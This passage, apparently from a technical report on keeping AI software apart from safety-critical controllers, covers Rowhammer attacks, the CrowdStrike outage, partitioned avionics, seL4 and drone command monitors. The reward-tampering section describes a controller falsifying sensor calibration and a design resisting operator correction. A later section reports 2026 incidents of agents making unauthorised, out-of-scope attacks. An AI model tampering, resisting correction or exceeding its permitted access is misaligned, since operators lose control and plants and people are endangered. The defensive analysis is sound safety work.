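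Each recording lasted only ten minutes, though, or about 600,000 cycles. A recording that long with no misses shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1 in 200,000, which at this speed is one every 200 seconds. The size of the deviations is more reassuring, since the worst was about 0.3 ms and a missed cycle means a delay of a full millisecond. But the test covered one kind of workload on one chip, and a later software update could add a much heavier perception network.

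### Flipped bits

Interference can also change data. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Extremely intensive use of one area can disturb the charge in neighbouring cells and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, an effect called Rowhammer. The program responsible never writes to the cells that change, so ordinary memory permissions do not prevent the corruption.

A single flipped bit can cause harm. A computer might store the reactor's set point of 180 °C as the binary number 10110100. If the second digit flips, the number becomes 11110100, or 244. The controller would then shut the cooling valve to reach 244 °C, and the vessel would heat up until the independent trip acted at 195 °C.

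Researchers first found Rowhammer in the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to a graphics processor, the NVIDIA A6000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that one user of a shared graphics processor could tamper with another's data and reduce the accuracy of an AI model. According to *GPUThor* (2026), later attacks of this kind gave attackers control of the whole computer. A program with no authority over a plant could then gain whatever authority the computer has.

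The standard defence is error correction, which stores extra check bits with the data. Common versions can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but more flips can get past them. In 2025, NVIDIA recommended switching on error correction, which stopped the earlier attacks, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research. Error correction did not stop *GPUThor*, which produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as previous attacks on graphics processors.

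All of these flips came from programs written to cause them, so they don't show that a pump-wear predictor would corrupt memory by accident. Error correction is still worth having because it also repairs random faults. But a plant that runs untrusted software on the same processor as a controller can't rely on error correction alone to isolate the controller.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A program can also crash the whole computer, stopping everything else running on it. Operating systems normally prevent this by running most programs with limited privileges, so that a fault ends only the program that caused it. Code that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, doesn't have these limits, so a fault there can crash the whole machine.

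CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare among the affected services.

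CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that required the software to check 21 input values when the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list into invalid memory, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests missed the error because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. A separate checking program approved the update because it was also designed for 21 values.

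The update contained configuration data rather than new program code. CrowdStrike certified each new version of its software through Microsoft's testing programme, but it could send out configuration data between versions, and it did not release that data in stages. It has since added a check on the length of the list, started releasing updates in stages, and let customers choose when and where to install them.

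The faulty data was separate from the AI models in CrowdStrike's product, so this was not an AI failure. But a neural network's weights are also data, and a plant could easily test new weights less strictly than a new program. The AI itself seldom needs kernel privileges, though the driver for its graphics processor usually has them.

A backup computer would not have helped if it ran Windows and received the same update. In the beta-factor model, nearly all failures of this kind are shared. A different operating system did help, since CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux and macOS machines did not use the faulty file and kept working. For the cooling controller, such a crash would be worse than a slowdown, because the valve could stay in its last position while the vessel heated up.

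### Separate hardware

Most of these channels disappear if the AI has its own computer, with its own memory, graphics processor and power supply. A crash or a flipped bit in the AI's computer then affects only that computer, unless the AI sends bad data to the controller. The two computers can still share a network, a cabinet or an update service, so engineers have to check those separately.

Robot makers have often used small dedicated processors for the motors and a separate computer for perception. But Yen and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical as robots gain more sensors and accelerators, because each extra computer adds cost, wiring and parts that can fail. Hardware can also reduce interference within a single chip. Benz, for example, designed an addition to a chip's internal connections that restores the speed of time-critical programs when accelerators compete with them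 for memory.

Sharing a processor also saves less than it appears to, because protecting the important program uses some of the capacity. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Martín and colleagues found that a large image-recognition network processed 33 images a second with the whole graphics processor but only 18 with half of it. Strati and colleagues found that a scheduler sometimes had to hold back the background job so much that sharing no longer saved money.

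The case for separate hardware is strongest in a fixed plant. A second industrial computer for the pump-wear predictor would add some cost, but its weight wouldn't matter, and the predictor can wait a few seconds for its data. Weight and power are more limited in a drone or a car, so designers have more reason to share a chip. If they do, they have to show that the controller meets its deadlines under the heaviest load the AI can create.

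## Why would a learned system use access it was not meant to use?

Running the AI on a separate computer stops it from slowing down the cooling controller, but any write access the AI has still works over the network. Suppose the plant replaces the ordinary controller with a learned one. The learned controller only needs to move the cooling valve, but the maintenance account it uses can also change the temperature sensor's calibration, and nobody removed that permission.

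The controller could use the extra permission by mistake when the plant is in a condition that the training data did not include. It could also have learned in training that changing the calibration raises its score. If it is an agent, it could change the calibration as a step towards a goal that an operator gave it, even though nobody asked for that step. These causes need different remedies, and only one or two of them apply to some learned systems.

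| | Frozen network | Controller that keeps learning | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Yes | Yes, and the errors change as it learns | Yes |
| Unintended route to a score | Only a route it learned in training | Yes, including new routes it finds in service | Yes, from training or when its task includes a score it can affect |
| Unrequested steps towards a goal | No, unless it is part of a system that plans | Only if it plans ahead | Yes |

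### Ordinary error

Training shapes a network's output for conditions like those in the examples, but does little to determine its output under other conditions. Suppose the plant's records contain no temperature above 184 °C, at which the valve stood 60% open. If the vessel reaches 192 °C, the simple rule gives 40 + 5 × 12 = 100%, a fully open valve. A network trained on those records, which contain no opening above 60%, may well leave the valve at 60% when the vessel needs the most cooling.

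This kind of error mostly misuses access that the designers intended. A small network has a fixed set of outputs. If its only output goes to the valve, even a huge error can't change the sensor's calibration, even if the network's account has permission to. That protection disappears if engineers add an output that corrects the sensor for drift. An agent writes commands as text, so its outputs aren't fixed in this way. If it confuses two sensors with similar names, it can change the wrong one, and the mistake can affect anything its tools can reach.

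### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Two experiments in electronics show how a search for a high score can use physical effects that no designer had in mind. The first, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used 100 cells, configured by a string of 1,800 bits. The algorithm began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip, measured how well the resulting circuit worked, and bred the next 50 mainly from the better ones, with random changes.

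The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This was difficult because the circuit had no clock and no outside components with which to time the signal, and each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. Each circuit received ten half-second bursts in random order. Its score was essentially

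score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

Thompson had to correct even this simple score because small quirks in the measuring equipment gave some credit to useless circuits that only copied their input to their output, and the search got stuck on them. He added two calibration constants so that such circuits would score zero.

By about generation 4,100, after two or three weeks, the best circuit worked without a visible fault. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers would normally treat either effect as interference, but this circuit relied on it to work.

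The evolved circuit transferred poorly to other conditions. It worked perfectly over the temperature range in which it evolved, about 31 ± 5 °C, but at 43.0 °C and 23.5 °C its output flickered for one of the tones. Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, where the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit from the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

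The algorithm had scored every circuit on one small patch of silicon, so its scores did not penalize designs that relied on that patch. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A controller that learns by trial and error on a single reactor has the same weakness. It might learn to rely on a valve that sticks slightly, and then control the reactor worse after a technician replaces the valve.

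### The oscillator that became a radio

Thompson's circuit did its job, if in a strange way. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe circuits that scored well without doing theirs. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, with a frequency of 25 kHz. The parts were ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, with no capacitors, which normally set the timing. For any signal above 60 Hz, the score was

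score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is the 25 kHz target, and k is a constant. The equipment took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. Below 60 Hz only strength counted, so that the frequency of hum from the 50 Hz mains supply would not add to the score.

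The first term rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. Layzell added this because transistors almost never oscillate by chance, and earlier attempts that rewarded only real oscillation had failed. The second term also gave partial credit, so a signal that wandered between 18 and 22 kHz and averaged 20 kHz would earn about 65% of the maximum for frequency.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits earned high scores with weak signals whose frequency jumped about. These circuits appear to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and those signals were steady enough to pass a 2-millisecond measurement. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

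In a room without computers, such a circuit would have nothing to amplify. Some of the real oscillators were fragile too, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping a typical oscillator's transistors for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope used to measure them. None of this could show up in the score because the surroundings stayed the same during the tests.

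Both experiments are small, and engineers train neural networks differently. Still, these circuits had no knowledge of their surroundings and no ability to plan, so a learned system can use a route its designers overlooked without being intelligent. It needs many trials on real equipment and a score that can't distinguish the intended solution from another one. Training in simulation removes the physical routes, since a simulation contains only the effects its programmers put in. But the controller may then learn to rely on mistakes in the simulation, in which case it usually works badly at the plant.

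### Reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the actions that earn a higher numerical reward more likely. A program usually calculates the reward from sensor readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when a system can gain by interfering with this process instead of doing its task.

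A learned system can tamper with its reward function, the program that calculates its reward, or with the function's input. In an imaginary example of input tampering, a self-driving car has a fault in its GPS receiver. The car finds that it can use the fault to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. A system has an incentive to tamper if it can and if doing so raises its reward.

The reactor's temperature sensor can meet both conditions. Suppose the plant trains the controller to hold the target temperature while saving cooling water, with the score

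score = −|reading − 180| − 0.1 × valve opening

where the reading is in °C and the opening in per cent. Suppose also that the vessel settles at 190 °C when the valve is 30% open.

| Behaviour | True temperature | Reading | Valve opening | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the vessel on target | 180 °C | 180 °C | 40% | −4 |
| Saves water | 190 °C | 190 °C | 30% | −13 |
| Saves water and makes the sensor read 10 °C low | 190 °C | 180 °C | 30% | −3 |

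The tampering controller gets the best score. As in the earlier recalibration example, it has also made the alarm sound too late, although the score does not reward disabling an alarm. If it could hold the reading at 180 °C permanently, it could shut the valve and earn the maximum score of 0 while the vessel heated up towards the independent trip at 195 °C. If a trip lowered its score and it had permission to change the trip's threshold, it would gain by raising that too.

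Removing the calibration permission prevents the tampering described in the table, but the system may still be able to tamper physically, using only the valve. If the sensor sits close to the cooling jacket, sudden bursts of cold water might chill the metal around it while the middle of the vessel stays hot. Everitt and colleagues would also count this as input tampering, since they include cases such as putting a picture in front of a camera. A second sensor in the middle of the vessel would expose the tampering.

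### Proposed remedies

Everitt and colleagues describe a system that is discouraged from tampering with its reward function because it judges all its future plans by the function it has now. Suppose the controller could edit its scoring program to give full marks at any temperature. After the edit, it would have no reason to keep the vessel from overheating. But the present program gives an overheated vessel a low score, so the controller gains nothing by making the edit.

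If a system with this design takes into account that changing its function will change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect its present function, even from operators who want to correct it. At the reactor, it might resist a new target of 175 °C. A variant of the design plans as though its present function will always guide its actions. It has no reason to resist a correction or to cause one, but it also can't prepare for one.

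Another approach is to have the system learn what its operators want in a way that its own actions can't bias. For example, it can pursue the reward function that the operators would have chosen if it had followed a fixed, harmless routine. But it may then ignore a real correction that the operators wouldn't have made under that routine.

Neither approach solves the sensor problem, because a false reading leaves the reward function unchanged. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the full history of actions and readings, so that the reward program can detect the recalibration and penalise it. Everitt and colleagues call this conceptually simple but perhaps impractical, because someone must write a program that recognises acceptable histories without prescribing every action.

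The alternative is to score the system on its own best estimate of the true temperature. A controller that has made the sensor read 10 °C low can still estimate that the vessel is at 190 °C. Its score is then −10 − 3 = −13, well below the −4 it would earn by doing the job properly. This works only if the scoring program interprets the estimate correctly and other evidence, such as pressure, reveals the true temperature at least occasionally.

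The theory's diagrams can prove that a design has no incentive to tamper, but they can't prove that a system with a possible incentive will act on it. Everitt and colleagues wrote that the systems of their time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. They modelled systems that learn in service and left the case where training is separate from service for later work. A frozen controller receives no reward in service, so it could only repeat tampering that it had learned during training.

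Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as systems become more capable. Their worry is reasonable for very capable systems, but isolation is probably the best of these remedies for a small controller. An engineer can check that only a technician standing at the sensor can change its calibration, which is much easier than checking what a trained network has an incentive to do.

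### Agents that take unrequested steps

A language-model agent can misuse access even when it has no score to maximize. It receives a goal in words and uses general knowledge to work out the steps. Suppose an operator asks an agent to clear the list of active alarms before the shift changes. If its tools allow it, the agent could raise the temperature alarm's threshold from 190 to 205 °C. That step would achieve the stated goal, so it would not be an ordinary error. The agent could also find it on the first attempt, unlike the evolved radio, which took thousands of trials.

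In several incidents in 2026, AI systems took steps that nobody had requested. In July, about 700 agents in an OpenAI security test joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research non-profit METR. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own security tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older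 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Hugging Face case resembles reward tampering because the agents were trying to fool or alter the scorer, though the evidence about their motive is tentative. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited the researchers' investigation to one week of a two-month incident, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

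The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a May METR report of 44 incidents in which agents from several developers acted against their users' intentions. At AISI, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise. One model took 17 of the 19 actions, so the behaviour seems to vary a good deal between models.

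A later AISI test measured what models could do when told to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and had no human defenders in place. A fault in the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result doesn't show that an agent would attack a plant unprompted, but it does suggest that a barrier that stops one version of an agent may not stop the next.

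### Is ordinary error the larger risk?

In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and security services to power plants, argues that operators of critical infrastructure should treat the 2026 incidents as near-misses. There are good reasons to give them less weight. The agents were all general-purpose software under test, and none was controlling a plant. Their testers had asked them to solve security problems, a task much closer to an unauthorised attack than predicting pump wear is. Some of OpenAI's problems were also impossible, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out, so the agents had no legitimate way to solve them.

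The simulated attacks are open to similar objections. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it warns that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The model often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. But it occasionally completed attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. OpenAI claims in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI's simulations suggest the opposite. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so both results could be correct, but OpenAI was assessing its own product.

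A frozen controller has less in common with the systems in these incidents, because it doesn't search for new routes in service and can write only to the outputs that engineers connected. Ordinary errors also have many more chances to occur. A controller that acts once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year, so even one dangerous output in ten million would mean about three a year. The next decision would correct most of them, but an unfamiliar condition can last for hours and produce the same error every second. The two 737 MAX crashes and the 2003 blackout also began with ordinary faults, and none of the software involved was searching for a way around its limits.

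This case is convincing for a small frozen network, and a plant using one should spend most of its effort on unfamiliar conditions and bad sensors. It is weaker for agents and for controllers that keep learning. An ordinary error affects an alarm or a trip only if the alarm or trip shares something with the faulty part. But a system that pursues a score or a goal can gain by disabling a protection that blocks it, so its failures are more likely to remove several layers of protection at once. In the earlier reactor calculation, this greater likelihood more than outweighed the fault's rarity.

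Testing is also less informative about exploitation than about errors. Engineers can estimate a frozen network's error rate by running it on many recorded batches, if the records resemble future conditions. But an agent's good behavior without access to the calibration is little evidence of how it will behave once it has access, or when its task turns out to be impossible.

More varied training data reduces ordinary errors, but it doesn't reduce the reward a system can gain from a false calibration. Removing the system's calibration permission prevents it from changing the calibration, whether through an error, a learned trick or an agent's unrequested step, as long as the restriction holds. It doesn't prevent wrong commands to the cooling valve, because the controller has to be able to move the valve.

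## How do aircraft keep programs apart on one computer?

Removing an AI's permission to change a calibration works only if something other than the AI enforces the restriction, which on a shared computer is usually the operating system. Aircraft designers have relied on operating systems to enforce such restrictions since the 1990s, when they began to run programs of very different importance on the same processors.

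### From separate computers to shared ones

Traditionally, each automated function on an aircraft, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust), had its own computer. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains that a fault in one function rarely affected another because the functions shared almost nothing. They did exchange data, but designers could make each function check what it received and tolerate an erratic source.

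This could require as many as 50 processors for the major functions of a large airliner, partly because designers install several copies of important computers. Functions also couldn't share spare processors, so one faulty processor in one function could prevent take-off even if other functions had working spares.

Separation also caused safety problems. Thrust and pitch affect each other, but the autothrottle controlled one and the autopilot the other, so in turbulence each kept disrupting the other's control. Rushby argues that such poor coordination led to complicated autopilot modes that confused pilots. Investigators have linked this confusion to many fatal crashes.

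Manufacturers therefore moved to shared computers, an approach called integrated modular avionics. Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) describes Boeing's AIMS as the first such system in air transport and says its shared cabinets handle the processing for ten aircraft systems. On the Boeing 787, a common core hosts up to 80 functions and replaces more than 100 separate units, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing 787* (2005). ESA's *Airbus A380* (2014) reports that sharing halved the number of processor units on the A380.

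A faulty function on a shared computer could occupy the processor so that nothing else runs, overwrite another function's memory, or send commands to that function's actuators. Rushby requires partitions to protect functions from each other at least as well as separate computers did. If the processor itself breaks, every partition on it stops, and the defence against that is still a second computer.

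Partitions also affect how much testing each program needs. Aviation authorities grade software from Level A, whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, down to Level E. Without partitions, designers have to hold every program on a computer to the standard of the most critical one, because a fault in any of them could spread to that one. Existing assurance methods don't fully cover neural networks, so it would be hard for a network to meet Level A. With a partition, the network could be held to a lower level and still share a computer with Level A flight controls, provided that a wrong output from it would do little harm.

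### An AI in a fixed schedule

ARINC 653, a standard first published in 1996, specifies how avionics operating systems separate programs in memory and in time. Each program runs in a partition with its own region of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to reach outside it. The operating system runs the partitions in a fixed, repeating schedule that engineers write in advance.

Suppose an aircraft's computer has one core and repeats this schedule every 100 ms. The AI recommends a fuel-saving speed, which the flight-control program can use or ignore.

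| Time in each frame | What runs |
|---|---|
| 0–10 ms | Flight control |
| 10–15 ms | Nothing |
| 15–40 ms | AI |
| 40–50 ms | Nothing |
| 50–60 ms | Flight control |
| 60–100 ms | Other programs |

The AI normally needs 20 ms, but an unusual input makes it need 40. On a computer that let each program run until it finished, the AI would continue until 55 ms and flight control would start 5 ms late. Under the fixed schedule, the operating system suspends the AI at 40 ms, after 25 ms of work, and flight control starts at 50 ms as usual. The AI resumes in the next frame, at 115 ms, and finishes at 130 ms. Even if it got stuck in an endless loop, it would use only its own 25 ms in each frame and take no time from flight control.

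A crash has a similarly limited effect. If the AI tries to write to flight control's memory, the processor blocks the write and alerts the operating system, which can stop the faulty process, restart the partition or shut it down. Flight control still runs on schedule. Unlike the CrowdStrike software, an AI in a partition doesn't run in the kernel, so its faults can't crash the whole computer in that way.

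Flight control must detect when the AI has stopped. Partitions exchange messages through channels that engineers define in advance, and one common type, a sampling port, keeps only the latest message. Flight control can read that message without waiting for the AI, but if the AI crashes, its last recommendation stays in the port indefinitely.

The remedy is to check the message's age. The AI sends its message between 15 and 40 ms, so the message is at most 85 ms old when flight control reads it at 100 ms. If the AI then crashes, the same message is at least 110 ms old at the next reading, at 150 ms. A rule to ignore messages older than 100 ms would catch this, but not the late answer from the overrun, which is only 20 ms old when read at 150 ms even though the AI based it on measurements from about 15 ms. The message should also include the time of the measurements.

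An operating system can comply with the ARINC 653 standard and still separate programs poorly. Rapita Systems, a software-testing company, quotes a warning in the standard that compliance does not assure "robust partitioning". The standard defines what the operating system should do, and engineers have to show separately that a particular computer does it.

### Several cores at once

On a single core, the AI is suspended while flight control runs, so the two don't compete for memory during that time. On a chip with several cores, the AI may run on another core at the same time. Flight control still gets its full 10 ms, but the interference described earlier may slow its work.

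Suppose flight control needs 7 ms when it runs alone, but 11 ms when it competes with the AI for memory. The operating system suspends flight control at 10 ms, just before it finishes, and it can't continue until 50 ms. The fixed schedule has turned a 4 ms slowdown into a delay of 40 ms or more in the command.

The American guidance on this problem is the FAA's AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). EASA, the European aviation regulator, published a nearly identical document, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors*, in 2022. Neither is mandatory. Under the European version, a company can use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it.

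Both documents apply to chips with at least two active cores and at least one program at Level A, B or C. They would therefore cover a chip that runs Level A flight controls and a low-level AI on different cores. For Level A and B software, the company has to:

- identify the interference channels that could affect its programs, and verify that its countermeasures work
- divide the chip's resources among the programs, and verify that their combined demand never exceeds what the chip can supply, even in the worst case
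- verify that every program works correctly and finishes in time when all the others are running
- find out what failures inside the chip could do, and contain them within the equipment

For the last of these, the FAA suggests a "safety net" that is independent of the processor. At Level C, the company can skip the resource and failure checks, and in some cases the interference analysis.

Partitions are robust if no program can corrupt another's storage or use more than its share of the chip's resources, and each program keeps within its allotted time whether the other cores are idle or busy. A company has a strong incentive to prove this, because it may then test each program separately. Otherwise, it has to use the real chip, with everything else running, to test any program still exposed to interference.

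Robust partitioning could matter a great deal for an AI that its developers update often, because engineers could test each new version on its own and check that it stays within its allocation. Without it, a new version that used memory more heavily could invalidate the flight controls' timing tests. But the partitioning software would have to meet the same assurance level as the most critical program it protects, so the AI's low assurance level would not make the operating system cheaper to certify.

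Some common AI computing practices also fit the guidance badly. The guidance is written for programs that stay on the cores assigned to them at start-up, so a system that moves work between cores needs extra justification. The FAA warns that automatic changes in clock speed may be undesirable for safety-critical programs. The guidance makes an exception for graphics processors that work under another core's control, but only on chips whose cores are linked by conventional avionics data buses and don't share memory. A small board whose graphics and ordinary processors share memory probably wouldn't qualify.

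### The seL4 kernel

Partitions are only as reliable as the kernel that enforces them. An AI that exploited a fault in the kernel could give itself more processor time or write to another program's memory. One way to reduce this risk is to make the kernel very small and prove mathematically that it works.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a kernel of this kind, seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Other services, such as network software, run outside it as ordinary programs. A computer has checked the proof that the kernel's code always behaves as specified.

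seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability identifies one object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with it. A program that has no capability for an object can't use it, and programs can't forge capabilities because the kernel stores them. The fuel-saving AI might need only the first two of these:

| Holder | Capability | What it permits |
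|---|---|---|
| AI | Read the sensor data | Use the current speed and altitude |
| AI | Send on the advice channel | Recommend a speed |
| Flight control | Receive on the advice channel | Read the recommendation |
| Flight control | Write to the actuators | Move the control surfaces |

The kernel enforces least privilege, so the AI can't write to the actuators. Researchers have proved two further properties that prevent the AI from getting the missing capability by asking the kernel for it.

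The first property is authority confinement. Engineers describe in a policy which components may affect which others, and the proof shows that no component will ever gain more authority than the policy allows. The second property, integrity, means that a component can change only the data the policy lets it change, even indirectly through requests to the kernel. If the AI's only right over flight control is to send it messages, the AI can fill flight control's message buffer and affect whether flight control is waiting for a message, but it can't change any of flight control's other data.

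These guarantees depend on assumptions about the hardware and the configuration. A proof about the kernel's code assumes that memory keeps its contents, so it doesn't protect against a Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory. A real system can also contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in assigning them could give the AI too much access. Klein and colleagues used software that generates the configuration from a design diagram and proves that the two match. When they wrote their paper, the proof for the program that sets up the system at start-up covered only a model of that program, not its actual code.

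The proof also doesn't cover timing channels, through which one component might learn about another by measuring how long an operation takes, even if neither can read the other's data. The integrity proof covers changes to data, not speed, so an AI on another core could slow down flight control without violating the proven property. An aircraft that used seL4 would still need a suitable schedule and the interference analysis in AC 20-193.

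### Attacks on a helicopter in flight

In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, the US military research agency DARPA tested this approach on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. One of the helicopter's computers controls its flight, and another, the mission computer, communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as a camera.

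In 2013, DARPA hired professional security testers to attack the helicopter's original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the testers broke in within an hour. Klein and colleagues write that the testers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere they chose.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software in stages. They first ran the existing mission software and its Linux operating system in a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) on top of seL4. This step alone added no security, because all the mission software was still in one compartment. They then split up the software and rewrote important parts in Ivory, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

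The team rebuilt only part of the system. The camera software, which they expected to have vulnerabilities, stayed on ordinary Linux in its own partition. The flight computer used VxWorks, a commercial operating system without seL4's proofs. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

| Test | What the attackers started with | Result |
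|---|---|---|
| Original software, 2013 | Outside access | Control of the helicopter |
| Rebuilt software, six weeks | Outside access and full documentation | No way in |
| Rebuilt software, from inside | Full control of the camera partition | No way out of the partition |
| Rebuilt software, in flight | The camera software and a maintenance device | No effect on safe flight |

The six-week limit comes from DARPA's *HACMS*. The test that began with a hostile program already running on the aircraft's computer is the most relevant to AI, because an AI in the camera partition would be in the same position. Such an AI could misuse the camera but not take over the rest of the mission computer.

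The crewed flight took place in February 2017, according to Klein and colleagues. One attack was meant to change the helicopter's route and another to disable its camera. Cofer and colleagues report that the new software stopped both. Klein and colleagues say the attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

The accounts also disagree about who was aboard. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls, while DARPA describes two test pilots "at the controls". This difference does not affect the technical result. Another DARPA document, *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, dates the programme's demonstration to 2016, though that may have been an earlier test. DARPA also makes the stronger claim that mathematics guaranteed the attackers would stay in the camera partition. Klein and colleagues had proofs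 about the kernel and parts of the configuration, but their argument for the security of the whole system was still informal.

All these accounts come from organisations that funded or did the work. The testers' final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, is also favourable and records no breach of isolation in the verified components. This is good evidence that the isolation worked on one helicopter against one group of attackers, but AISI's tests of successive AI models suggest that one attacker's failure may be weak evidence that a more capable attacker would also fail.

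A proof is more durable because, if its assumptions hold, a stronger AI has no better chance of gaining a forbidden capability than a weaker one. The stronger AI might still be better at finding a weakness that the proof doesn't cover, such as a configuration mistake or a fault in VxWorks. Designers who put a capable agent in a partition should therefore keep the unproven parts small and out of its reach.

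### Dangerous commands that the AI may send

A partition stops a bad program from interfering with other programs, but it doesn't check whether the commands that the program is allowed to send are safe. Suppose the AI at the reactor runs in a partition, has permission to move the cooling valve, and sends a command to shut it while the vessel is hot. The operating system delivers the command because it has the correct format, comes from an authorised sender and arrives on time. Similarly, a partition around MCAS would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS had authority to move the stabiliser.

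HACMS did not try to solve this problem. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user could give any command, including one that would destroy the aircraft. That assumption is reasonable for a military drone, whose operators may have good reasons to sacrifice it, but poor if the authorised user is an AI. The camera partition, though isolated, could also send false data to the program that managed the mission, and Klein and colleagues point out that this program has to check what it receives.

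*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines this weakness in drones. It defines a stealthy attack as one that uses only commands the drone's communication rules allow. In one example, the attacker opens the parachute while the drone is climbing. The autopilot's documentation says this should not happen, but the software doesn't check. In another, the attacker changes a flight setting to a value that is within its permitted range but, combined with other settings, makes the drone crash.

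Amorim and colleagues also describe an incident that involved no attacker, in which a pilot sent a list of waypoints twice and the drone later followed parts of its old mission instead of the new one. An AI that sends commands to a drone could make the same mistake or accidentally open the parachute at the wrong moment.

Their solution adds a monitor, a form of runtime guard, that checks each command against rules about the drone's current state. They use seL4 to separate the monitor and the flight software from the network software. This isolation prevents an attacker who has taken over the network software from bypassing the monitor. The monitor is still needed because the isolated flight software would otherwise accept any command that the communication rules allow.

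Amorim and colleagues measured how long messages took to arrive in simulations of two widely used autopilots.

| | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms |
| With isolation and the monitor | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms |

The monitor added about 0.25 ms. Isolation made little measurable difference to ArduPilot, but messages to PX4 took more than six times as long, mainly because of how the partitions exchanged messages. Amorim and colleagues think they could improve this exchange. A 7 ms delay hardly matters for a new waypoint, but it would be far too long in a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second.

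The monitor detected all three kinds of harmful command. This is limited evidence, because the researchers chose the cases, wrote rules to catch them, and tested everything in simulation. A monitor can miss a dangerous command that nobody thought to write a rule for. It can also block a useful one. For example, a skilled operator might break the parachute rule to slow the drone and avoid a collision.

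The monitor also needs its own sensor, as the reactor's trip does. If it used the same stuck temperature reading as the AI, it would approve a command to shut the valve while the vessel was hot.

### Autonomy software on seL4

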